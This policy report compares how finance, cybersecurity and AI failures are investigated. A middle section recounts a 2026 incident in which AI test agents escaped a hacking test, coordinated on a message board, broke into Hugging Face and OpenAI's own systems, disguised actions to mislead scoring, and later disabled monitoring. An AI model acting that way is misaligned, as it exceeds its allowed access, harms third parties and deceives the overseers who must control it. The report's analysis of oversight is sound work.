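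The proposal would also require firms to keep most of their business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). If one broker's clock ran 50 milliseconds fast and another's 50 milliseconds slow, their records could disagree by a tenth of a second. High-frequency traders can act many times in that interval, so an investigator might not be able to tell which firm acted first.

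### Why New York cleared Apple Card

Apple launched its credit card in August 2019 with Goldman Sachs, which decided whom to approve and how much each customer could borrow. That November, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him 20 times his wife's credit limit, even though they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not tell him why. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that he had received ten times his wife's limit, according to PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner*. Within days, Goldman raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

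Goldman's bank held a New York charter, so the state's Department of Financial Services could investigate it. The department reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed applicants who had complained and met with both companies. It also obtained the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the card's launch to the first complaints.

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) looked for two kinds of illegal discrimination. Disparate treatment means deliberately judging people differently because of a characteristic such as sex. Disparate impact means applying a seemingly neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The department's statisticians looked for disparate impact using regression analysis, which estimates how strongly one characteristic is associated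 with a result when others are held constant.

The department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It also asked Goldman to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department. The bank cited factors such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments, none of which the department found unlawful. Spouses who shared their finances often had quite different credit histories, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

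The report does criticize Goldman's customer service. The bank made customers wait six months before they could appeal a credit limit, and the department found that pressure to meet a launch date had made the problems worse. That finding is close to what a safety investigator would look for, but it concerns complaint handling, not the algorithm.

The evidence against deliberate discrimination is fairly strong, because the department had both the bank's internal records and a large sample. The statistical finding is harder for outsiders to check, because the report does not give approval rates or average limits for women and men, or list the characteristics the regression controlled for. It also does not explain how the department identified the women in the data, although federal rules generally bar card issuers from asking an applicant's sex.

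Suppose a couple earn the same salaries and pay their mortgage together, but only the husband's name is on the loan. His credit history is longer, so the model gives him a higher limit. Even a perfect regression would compare the wife with men whose histories are as short as hers and find no discrimination. That reasonably answers the legal question, but it does not show whether she is really more likely to default or whether the model has measured a shared household badly.

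To find out, an investigator could change one item at a time in the woman's application and rerun the model. The investigator could also look for a model that predicts defaults equally well with a smaller gap between women and men. The report describes neither test, though the department acknowledged that credit scores can perpetuate inequality even when lenders use them lawfully.

Applicants have limited means of finding out for themselves. Federal law requires a lender to explain a denial, but not the size of the credit limit it offers an approved applicant, so a woman who received a twentieth of her husband's limit had no legal right to know why.

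### Who examines lending algorithms now

A federal agency is now less likely to run New York's statistical test. In April 2025 Mark Paoletta, the CFPB's chief legal officer, told staff to halve the number of examinations and concentrate on the largest banks. In fair lending, he told them to pursue intentional discrimination with identified victims, not cases based only on statistics. That month the bureau also tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees, which led to a long court fight. In July Congress cut the maximum the CFPB can draw from the Federal Reserve by nearly half.

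In November 2025 the CFPB moved to remove disparate impact from Regulation B, its rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, arguing that the act does not authorize it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had stopped examining them for disparate impact that July. Lenders still may not intentionally treat women differently or intentionally use another characteristic as a stand-in for sex. But discrimination by an algorithm is often unintentional, and an examiner who looks only for intent can miss it.

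Supporters of the change argue that the disparate impact test pushes lenders to adjust their models until groups have similar results, which may itself mean treating people differently because of race or sex. Their argument is about what the law should forbid, and someone would still need to run the statistics to find out what a model does.

The table shows who routinely examines different kinds of financial software.

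| Software | Routine examiner |
|---|---|
| Lending model at a large national bank | The OCC for the bank's soundness and its control of models; the CFPB for consumer protection and fair lending |
| Personal loan model at a lender that is not a bank and has no partner bank | State licensing agencies; the CFPB only if it first designates the lender as a risk to consumers |
| Pricing model at a car or home insurer | State insurance departments |
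| Trading algorithm at a brokerage | The SEC and FINRA |
| General chatbot that people ask about loans or investments | None |

No federal examiner regularly visits the companies in the second, third and fifth rows. The states have long supervised insurance, and some have written rules for algorithms. Colorado requires life, car and health insurers to document how they guard against unfair discrimination when they use outside data. As with medical questions, no agency routinely inspects a general chatbot's answers about retirement accounts.

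States can also enforce their own lending laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's model had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at each applicant's college. The inquiry identified this specific input because using it was the alleged violation. In the Apple Card case the department found no violation, so it had no comparable reason to publish how the model worked.

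### The case that finance needs no new investigator

Finance arguably needs a new investigator less than any other sector. The SEC and FINRA can demand a brokerage's records without waiting for an accident, and bank supervisors have pressed banks to test their models since 2011. After the flash crash, regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares within about a month and banned placeholder quotes before the end of the year. By contrast, NHTSA took no comparable step on the automation data that the NTSB requested in 2017.

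An enforcement case can also produce a good explanation of a software failure. On August 1, 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its system sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. In an October 2013 order, the SEC traced the failure to a technician who had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function, which the update accidentally reactivated. The SEC fined Knight $12 million under a rule that requires brokers to control their automated orders, so to prove the violation it had to explain what had gone wrong with the controls.

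This argument is persuasive for trading inside a single market. It is weaker when an event spreads from futures to shares, because the SEC and CFTC still have separate data and no duty to produce a joint report. They would also be judging their own rules. For lending, the argument depends on examiners, and the government has cut back their numbers and instructions since 2025.

The audit trail shows when a firm placed an order, at what price and for how many shares, but not why its software placed it. This limit will matter more as firms use AI to trade. In 2010 investigators could read the rule that made the mutual fund company's program sell 9 percent of recent volume. To investigate a model that learned its strategy from data, they would need the exact version that was trading and the information it had received, and the audit trail records neither.

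## AI agents that acted outside their tests in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion but could not tell whose agents were responsible. OpenAI had extensive records of the agents' actions but did not connect them to the break-in until a week after it ended. No federal agency had a duty to explain the event. The most detailed independent account came from three researchers whom OpenAI let into its offices for six days.

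### Eight weeks of warnings

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability but meant to keep the agents off the open internet. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and the rest from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

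| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training runs reach the internet without permission and leave one another messages on an internal service | An OpenAI team sees some of this |
| June 26–27 | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator control of that service | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to the test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
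| July 4–5 | The service fails under the agents' heavy use | Responders discover the takeover, shut the service down and rebuild it |
| July 7–8 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests, and agents reach the internet again | No sign that anyone did |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, which it has reported to law enforcement | The public |
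| July 19 | Agents gain control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems | A security alert reaches OpenAI's responders |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI and Hugging Face, after comparing evidence |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were involved | The public |

By June 27, OpenAI's responders had traced suspicious activity to the test and knew that the agents were using the service as a message board. In early July they found the takeover, told the service's developer about the flaw that allowed it, and let testing resume two days after the discovery. Both decisions may have looked reasonable at the time, since staff expect to see hacking during a hacking test and had no reason yet to think that anyone outside the company would be affected.

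OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and that its incident response leaders had not understood why the agents' messages mattered. It now plans to set severity levels for such behavior and make clear who can pause a test. These are sensible fixes for poor coordination, but the technical report does not explain why the on-call staff saw no need to stop on June 27, or whether they had the authority to do so. An NTSB team would have interviewed them about what they knew.

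On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had exposed OpenAI's data. Neither company suspected that OpenAI was connected to the attack. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found the stored credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because an intruder had taken them. Both companies' evidence also included an OpenAI server name and an outside account that the agents had used.

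Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder but did not know which model had carried them out. The commercial AI models it first used to analyze the log refused to process real attack commands, so it switched to a Chinese open-weight model running on its own computers. Hugging Face and OpenAI each had part of the evidence, and they combined it only because both chose to share. An investigator with authority over both companies could have demanded the records, though it would first have had to suspect OpenAI.

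The known damage was limited. The agents obtained internal data and credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets. They also got into four accounts on four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI did not name the services but said it would notify their owners.

### What METR could and could not examine

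METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI models, sent two of its staff to OpenAI, along with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice as questions arose about the data. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

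METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

METR also found that the agents broke in mainly to look for information about the software that would score them. Their written reasoning shows that they expected this software to disqualify answers obtained in the wrong way, though as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. Early accounts, including a letter from 15 state attorneys general, had described the break-in as an attempt to steal an answer key, but METR found that the agents could already work out the answers they needed.

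Many of the agents involved had tasks that could not be solved as instructed. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is true of roughly 30 to 40 percent of its targets. OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that keep trying for a long time, and messages that drew other agents in. The two accounts agree that some tasks were impossible, so this is a fairly convincing explanation of how the attack began.

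METR's account is less complete on why the models behaved this way. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in some cases, which might explain why so many followed one another's requests. METR could not pursue this because the seven questions it had agreed on with OpenAI, one of them added at OpenAI's request, did not cover how the behavior arose in training. They also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the warnings, its planned remedies, or the takeover of its own systems on July 19. OpenAI maintains that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack. METR thought those safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not test this.

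The agents had tried to falsify the evidence, a problem that crash investigators rarely face. METR estimates that in over 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent disguised at least one action as something else. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR found no agent that had succeeded in deleting its history, but it could not rule out that one had, partly because agents later gained wider control of OpenAI's systems.

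The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyze them. METR found that these agents made errors, including one that left out a large amount of data, and that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. It noticed no deliberate deception but was not confident that it would have noticed it. The researchers checked what they could by hand. For example, they traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the main message board.

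METR could not question the research model that did most of the damage because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a reasonable safety measure, but it meant that METR could not put the model in the same situation again and change one condition at a time, which would have been the most useful experiment.

OpenAI did not pay METR, but it gave METR free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. Under their agreement, METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, and OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. For example, METR's private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only 30. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the redactions noted in the text.

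METR knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and it acknowledged that this affected some of its decisions about editing and negotiating redactions. It stands by its findings, which don't look especially lenient toward OpenAI. But an investigator with legal powers would not face the same pressure, because it would not depend on companies to invite it.

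### What law enforcement, the states and the Senate obtained

The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its own models were responsible. The FBI may have the strongest means of obtaining evidence, because it can seek search warrants and, through prosecutors, subpoenas. But its job is to find out whether someone committed a crime. The main federal law against hacking punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended this. An FBI investigation could therefore end without charges or a public explanation.

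The states began with a letter on August 3, in which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, including those on earlier intrusions by its agents and any internal complaints about the safety of its tests. They also asked it to stop this kind of hacking test until it could show the tests were under control, and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing. The letter did not compel OpenAI to hand over anything, but the attorneys general warned that a court could punish the company for destroying evidence if a lawsuit followed. That protects the records from June and early July, which no outsider has examined in detail.

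OpenAI promised to give the attorneys general a technical report and publish its findings, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. It published a detailed report, though Platformer pointed out that no law required it to.

Alabama then issued a subpoena for all potentially relevant documents and data, which the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced on August 24. The subpoena is based on the Alabama Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws, so the state has to connect a break-in at a technology company with harm to Alabama's consumers. The subpoena may still produce the internal records that METR did not see.

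California had an additional reason to get involved. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that included security commitments, and he was investigating the breach by early September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. He sued on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of being a "public nuisance" that endangers others. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

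The nuisance claim could lead a court to examine the cause more closely than most consumer protection cases do. To win, California will probably try to show that OpenAI knew its tests were dangerous and continued them, which would make the decisions of June 27 and July 7 central evidence. Lawyers could question the on-call staff under oath. A settlement could still keep the answers private, as one did in the Character.AI case.

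Congress has also asked questions. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* links to the outlet's coverage of a probe by Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri. A Senate committee can subpoena witnesses and publish what it learns, but a senator acting alone can only ask for information. The breach also prompted new bills. In the same article, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who propose a federal investigating body, say that as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident had OpenAI's consent. That was a fair description of the technical work when they wrote it, except for Hugging Face's study of its own systems.

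### Later incidents took longer to come out

Three other incidents show that quick disclosure depends heavily on who discovers the problem. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the victim on the day it recognized that its agents were involved, and told the public a day later. But Hugging Face had already discovered the break-in, announced it and called the authorities, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent.

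The breach of Services Australia, the agency that pays Australia's welfare benefits, happened in June. OpenAI knew about it in August but did not tell the Australian government until September. Better monitoring would shorten the delay before a company discovers a breach, but only a deadline or the company's own decision to act faster would shorten the delay before it informs the victim.

In July, the Philadelphia police received a false tip written by an AI agent, but its origin did not become known until late September. A police department gets many unreliable tips and has no obvious reason to suspect that an AI agent wrote one. By then, officers could have spent weeks on the false lead, and their memories of how they handled it would have faded.

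Anthropic's disclosure concerned 20 incomplete visa applications. An immigration office would probably treat an unfinished form as a careless applicant's mistake, and only the company's records could connect the 20 forms to one cause. The incident was perhaps trivial compared with a break-in, but an investigator would want to know whether the agents stopped by themselves or something blocked them. If something blocked them, the same fault might have produced 20 complete applications.

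In all three cases, the people affected were far less likely than Hugging Face to work out what had happened. So in practice, the developer decides whether an outside inquiry can begin.

### What state law requires companies to report

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to require developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027, so it did not apply to any of these events.

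| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Certain incidents that cause death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Largely similar to California's triggers |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
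| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; in an imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Duty to find the cause | None | None |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

These thresholds are high. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no harm on that scale. An unfinished visa application also falls far short, and a false tip to the police would count only if the consequences were grave.

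The trigger for deception fits better, but it is still open to argument. METR found agents disguising their actions to mislead the scoring software. The law excludes behavior in a test designed to elicit it, and OpenAI could argue that ExploitGym invites a model to get past defenses. The state could answer that the test was meant to measure hacking of assigned targets, not deception of OpenAI. Both sides would then have to argue whether the incident demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

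Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These agents were doing work for the company rather than taking a test, so the law's exclusion would be harder to invoke in this case.

The 15-day reporting period also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. If the Hugging Face breach qualified and OpenAI discovered it on July 20, the report was due on August 4, two weeks after the company had told the public. If the takeover that responders found on July 5 also qualified, that report was due on July 20. The earlier report would have been much more useful to an investigator, but OpenAI would have sent it while it still saw the problem as a flaw in one internal service.

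California's Office of Emergency Services mainly coordinates the state's response to earthquakes, fires and other disasters. SB 53 lets it receive and review reports and pass them to other officials, but gives it no power to subpoena a developer's logs or enter its offices. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office's annual summaries, due from 2027, must be anonymized, so a company could comply fully without the public learning which model had failed or why.

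New York's chosen recipient, the Department of Financial Services, has more relevant experience. It examined Goldman Sachs's lending model in the Apple Card case and knows how to analyze a company's data. The RAISE Act directs a new office in the department to assess large developers and publish annual reports, which could help identify patterns of failure. The act does not require the office to reconstruct individual incidents, and the department's authority over banks it has chartered does not automatically extend to AI developers.

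### Federal guidance without a federal duty

The White House's Super Intelligence Force has called for immediate disclosure of such incidents. This standard is stricter than either state's, and OpenAI's notice to the Australian government would not have met it. The call does not create a legal duty, and a company that waits a month breaks no federal rule, but the delay may annoy officials it depends on for contracts and export licenses.

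In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued recommended practices for AI agents. Their guidance introduced the term "control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

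The definition of a control incident is broader than California's triggers because it requires neither injury nor a risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach clearly meets it. The takeover of OpenAI's internal service on June 26, which harmed nobody outside the company, probably does too. One near miss occurred on May 8, when an agent working on a spreadsheet task needed files from the internet, tried to get around the restriction blocking its access, and failed. A company that had recorded and examined that attempt would have had two months to prepare for the events of July.

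The practices also advise companies to preserve evidence and look for the causes of an incident, which can be hard to do while containing it. During the July breach, OpenAI's responders had to delete the accounts the agents had created, shut down the channels they used and rebuild the affected computers on July 20. Each step stopped the agents from doing further damage but could also have destroyed part of the record. OpenAI kept the storage of the service it had shut down on July 5 and locked away copies of the research model. An airline has a legal duty to preserve such evidence after a crash.

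The October practices are not binding. NIST cannot enforce its standards on AI developers, and the NSA and CISA did not issue the practices as regulations. A plaintiff could still cite the practices in court as evidence of what a careful developer does, and a federal agency could write them into its contracts. Of the measures described here, only the two state laws require American developers in general to report, and one has not yet taken effect. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission, which has legal powers over the same models, plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month.

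### Assessors inside the companies

The companies responded to the summer's incidents partly by giving outsiders more regular access. Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*). OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in mid-November (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
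|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they may see | Much of what an employee can see | What falls within the scope agreed with each organization |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | The assessors publish independently |
| The company's control | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

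Other evaluators at Anthropic get less access and more limited rights to publish. On paper, METR has a stronger position at Anthropic than it had at OpenAI in August, when OpenAI could remove almost anything that was not public. Much will depend on how Anthropic interprets "narrow." Outsiders can judge that only if METR indicates what has been removed, as it did in its August report.

Permanent access could solve the August investigation's main problem, which was its late start. METR arrived more than a week after OpenAI had shut down the tests, and spent much of its effort reconstructing events from files that others had selected. An assessor already working inside OpenAI in June might have heard about the message board and asked why the test was still running. That would have been more useful than a report written afterward, provided that the agreed scope covered training and internal tests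 as well as models about to be released.

Anthropic compared its METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Both have daily access, but METR staff lack a bank examiner's authority. A bank examiner represents a government agency, can legally demand records, and stays even if the bank dislikes the findings. METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it assesses. An assessor at one developer also cannot demand evidence from another developer or from a victim such as Hugging Face. Explaining the July incident required records from both the developer and the victim.

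## The Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022 to 2025

For almost three years, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US federal panel loosely modeled on the NTSB, investigated major computer security failures and published the lessons. It completed three reviews, the last of which severely criticized Microsoft, a major supplier of software to the government. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, during a fourth review. The board never investigated an AI failure, but like METR at OpenAI, it needed companies to cooperate, so its work is a good test of how far an official investigator can get by relying on cooperation.

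### How the board worked

In May 2021, President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to create the board. A few months earlier, investigators had discovered that Russian hackers had broken into several federal agencies by hiding malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds. The board's first members began serving in February 2022. No statute established the board, so any later president could abolish it without Congress's approval.

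CISA, the cybersecurity agency of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), lists 15 members from the government and the private sector in *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members*. Robert Silvers, a DHS under secretary, chaired the board, and Heather Adkins, a Google vice president, was deputy chair. The secretary of homeland security had delegated the choice of members to CISA's director, according to the agency's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). All of the members had other jobs, and the board had no permanent investigators.

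The board had no subpoena power. It could review only incidents assigned by the president, the secretary of homeland security or CISA's director, as Hanson reports in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (2026). Its charter covered "significant cyber incidents," which a presidential directive defines by the harm they cause, so an accidental outage could qualify.

Biden ordered the board to review the SolarWinds attack first, but DHS gave it a different case, and it never reviewed SolarWinds. *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), the record of a hearing that January by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, includes testimony from John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents 80 large technology companies. He described SolarWinds as partly an attack on identity systems, the software that checks who is logging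 in. The hackers who broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023 also exploited an identity system, so a review of SolarWinds might have exposed some of the same weaknesses before that break-in.

### Log4j and Lapsus$

The board's first case was a flaw in Log4j, free code that records a program's activity and that developers had built into many products. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run commands on other people's computers. DHS asked the board to assess the flaw and the response to it, and to recommend improvements, according to OODA Loop's *Cyber Safety Review Board launched by DHS*. In July 2022 the board reported that vulnerable copies would probably stay in use for a decade or longer.

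The second report, in August 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who got into large companies partly by taking over employees' phone numbers. The report made ten recommendations. CISA's *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (2024) notes that hackers used similar techniques against the casino companies Caesars and MGM the next month, which suggests that the board had identified a real weakness. The Federal Communications Commission cited the report when it warned mobile carriers about fraudulent transfers of phone numbers.

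Tarah Wheeler, the head of a cybersecurity company, also testified at the Senate hearing. She said the two reviews had led to advice to "patch stuff and use better multifactor authentication," which people in her field already knew. She wanted the board to trace each point where an organization's procedures had failed.

Her criticism is largely fair, and the choice of cases probably contributed to the problem. Only the Microsoft case gave the board a single failure to reconstruct, the way the NTSB reconstructs a crash. Log4j was one flaw that affected thousands of organizations, and Lapsus$ was a group of people.

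### The stolen Microsoft key

In May 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government began reading email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. They broke into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

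When someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a kind of digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a signing key from 2016 and used it to forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made Exchange Online accept it for business and government accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw let the hackers open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox.

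Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It was still replacing its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether that year after the manual process contributed to a major outage. It had no system to warn staff that an old key was still active.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department paid for a premium license that included a log of mailbox access, and its security staff had written their own alert for unusual entries. The Commerce Department had no such license. Microsoft turned on the logging after the break-in, but Commerce could not use it to see what the hackers had done before it was turned on.

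The board gathered evidence from 20 organizations that took part voluntarily. Microsoft gave briefings and written answers, and the board thanked it for its full cooperation. Google, Amazon and Oracle explained how they protected their own identity systems. Google records many of the tokens it issues in a database, so it can recognize one that it did not issue. The comparison with these companies is strong evidence that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. A company investigating itself would have trouble getting this information from its competitors.

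The board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and gave seven reasons. Several are persuasive, including the series of avoidable errors, the failure to notice the stolen key, and the lack of safeguards that other cloud companies had. The board also said Microsoft had let an engineer from a company it had bought connect a laptop to its network without detecting that hackers had compromised the laptop. Two other reasons are weaker. One was a separate Russian intrusion that the board had not investigated. The other was the importance of Microsoft's products, which is a reason to expect high standards but not evidence that the company fell short of them.

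The board never found out how the hackers obtained the key. Microsoft had examined 46 hypotheses but lacked the logs to settle the question. A subpoena would not have helped, because Microsoft had never kept those logs. The board recommended that cloud companies log all access to such keys and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires.

The board got Microsoft to correct a false impression about the cause. On September 6, 2023, Microsoft announced that the hackers had probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. Soon afterward, Microsoft realized that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It told the board in November but didn't correct the public statement. It considered the errors "not material." After the board asked repeatedly, Microsoft published a correction on March 12, 2024, eight days before the date on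 the board's report. Until then, customers had reason to think that Microsoft had found the cause and fixed it.

### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft revoked the key and fixed the flaw within weeks of the discovery. In November 2023, while the review was under way, it announced the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program. The board can't take credit for starting that program, but its report probably strengthened it. The following May, Microsoft expanded the program and tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security. In June its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised.

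In *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), Rob Joyce, a board member who had led cybersecurity at the NSA, credited Microsoft with "significant effort" to improve its basic security. He was well placed to judge, but he wrote only days after the report came out. The board had no power to check Microsoft's progress later. It asked CISA to find out each year which of the board's recommended practices the big cloud companies were using, and to name any that refused to answer.

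Microsoft also had unusually strong reasons to cooperate, because it sells heavily to the government and several of the victims were senior officials. A company with fewer federal customers might have declined to answer the board's questions, and the board could not have forced it to answer.

### The Senate hearing and the department's draft bill

At the January 2024 hearing, three witnesses broadly supported the board but wanted to change it. Wheeler compared it to an NTSB whose investigators were the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta Air Lines executive. The concern was that members from industry might help judge their employers' competitors or learn those competitors' secrets.

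The Microsoft review illustrates the difficulty of avoiding conflicts of interest. Adkins is not on its list of participants, which suggests she stepped aside because of her job at Google. Dmitri Alperovitch acted as deputy chair instead. He had left CrowdStrike, the security company he co-founded, but it competes with Microsoft and was one of the 20 organizations that gave the board information. This let Microsoft's defenders argue that the findings were biased, though it does not show that they were. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told the senators that a board with no potential conflicts would know too little about the systems it investigated. He proposed a core of full-time members, with substitutes for anyone who had to withdraw.

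The witnesses also wanted clear, public criteria for choosing cases. Wheeler argued in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents*, that the board had "fallen away" from its mission of writing a definitive history of major incidents.

They disagreed about whether the board should have subpoena power. Wheeler said the real answers are often "about three layers deeper" than what companies volunteer, but she would give the power only to an independent board. Miller thought it was too early to decide, because CISA was still writing rules on which incidents companies must report. He also warned that subpoenas would damage CISA's cooperative relationship with industry. Herr replied that an incident report is like the label on a folder, and an investigation supplies the contents.

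DHS had already proposed several remedies in 2023, in CISA's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*. Congress never passed the draft.

| Weakness | Remedy in the draft | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| No statute | A place in the Homeland Security Act | The secretary would appoint every member, with no protection against removal |
| Choice of cases | The board could open a case itself by a two-thirds vote | No public criteria |
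| Conflicts of interest | Private-sector members must stay out of matters in which their employer has a financial interest | These members would be unpaid and could keep outside jobs |
| No subpoena power | Subpoenas enforceable in court, if two thirds of the federal members voting agree | Government bodies would be exempt |
| No permanent staff | The secretary assigns permanent staff | The staff would depend on the department |

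The draft also gave companies a reason to cooperate before they received a subpoena. Regulators could not base an enforcement action solely on information a company had volunteered, and plaintiffs could not use the company's submission in court. Information the board subpoenaed would get neither protection.

But the finished report would go to the secretary, who could share only "portions thereof" with the public. A secretary who disliked a finding about DHS could therefore have withheld it. The NTSB, by contrast, decides for itself what to publish.

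### The dismissal

DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, in January 2025, at the start of President Trump's second term. It said it wanted to cut costs, and the decision was not necessarily a response to the board's work. The board was then reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked hacking campaign against American telephone and internet companies. Four Democratic senators later wrote that DHS had "effectively terminated" that review, and the board never published any findings from it.

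Some of the board's critics had reasonable grounds for a pause. Representative Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, asked DHS to review the board's structure before appointing anyone, because he saw no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest. In September 2025, *What’s Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) called the board vital but said the administration could improve on its original design. As of November 2026, DHS had not announced any new members.

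The board criticized a powerful company despite sitting inside the executive branch, but its position there meant that the officials who assigned its cases could also end them. Eleven months before the dismissals, the Atlantic Council (2024) had recommended establishing the board in law, partly to protect it from political calculation. The department's own draft would have protected the board only partially, because it required the secretary to maintain a board but would still have let a new secretary replace every member in the middle of a review.

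### Four outages in November 2026

Over six days in November 2026, major systems failed at Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase and the NSA.

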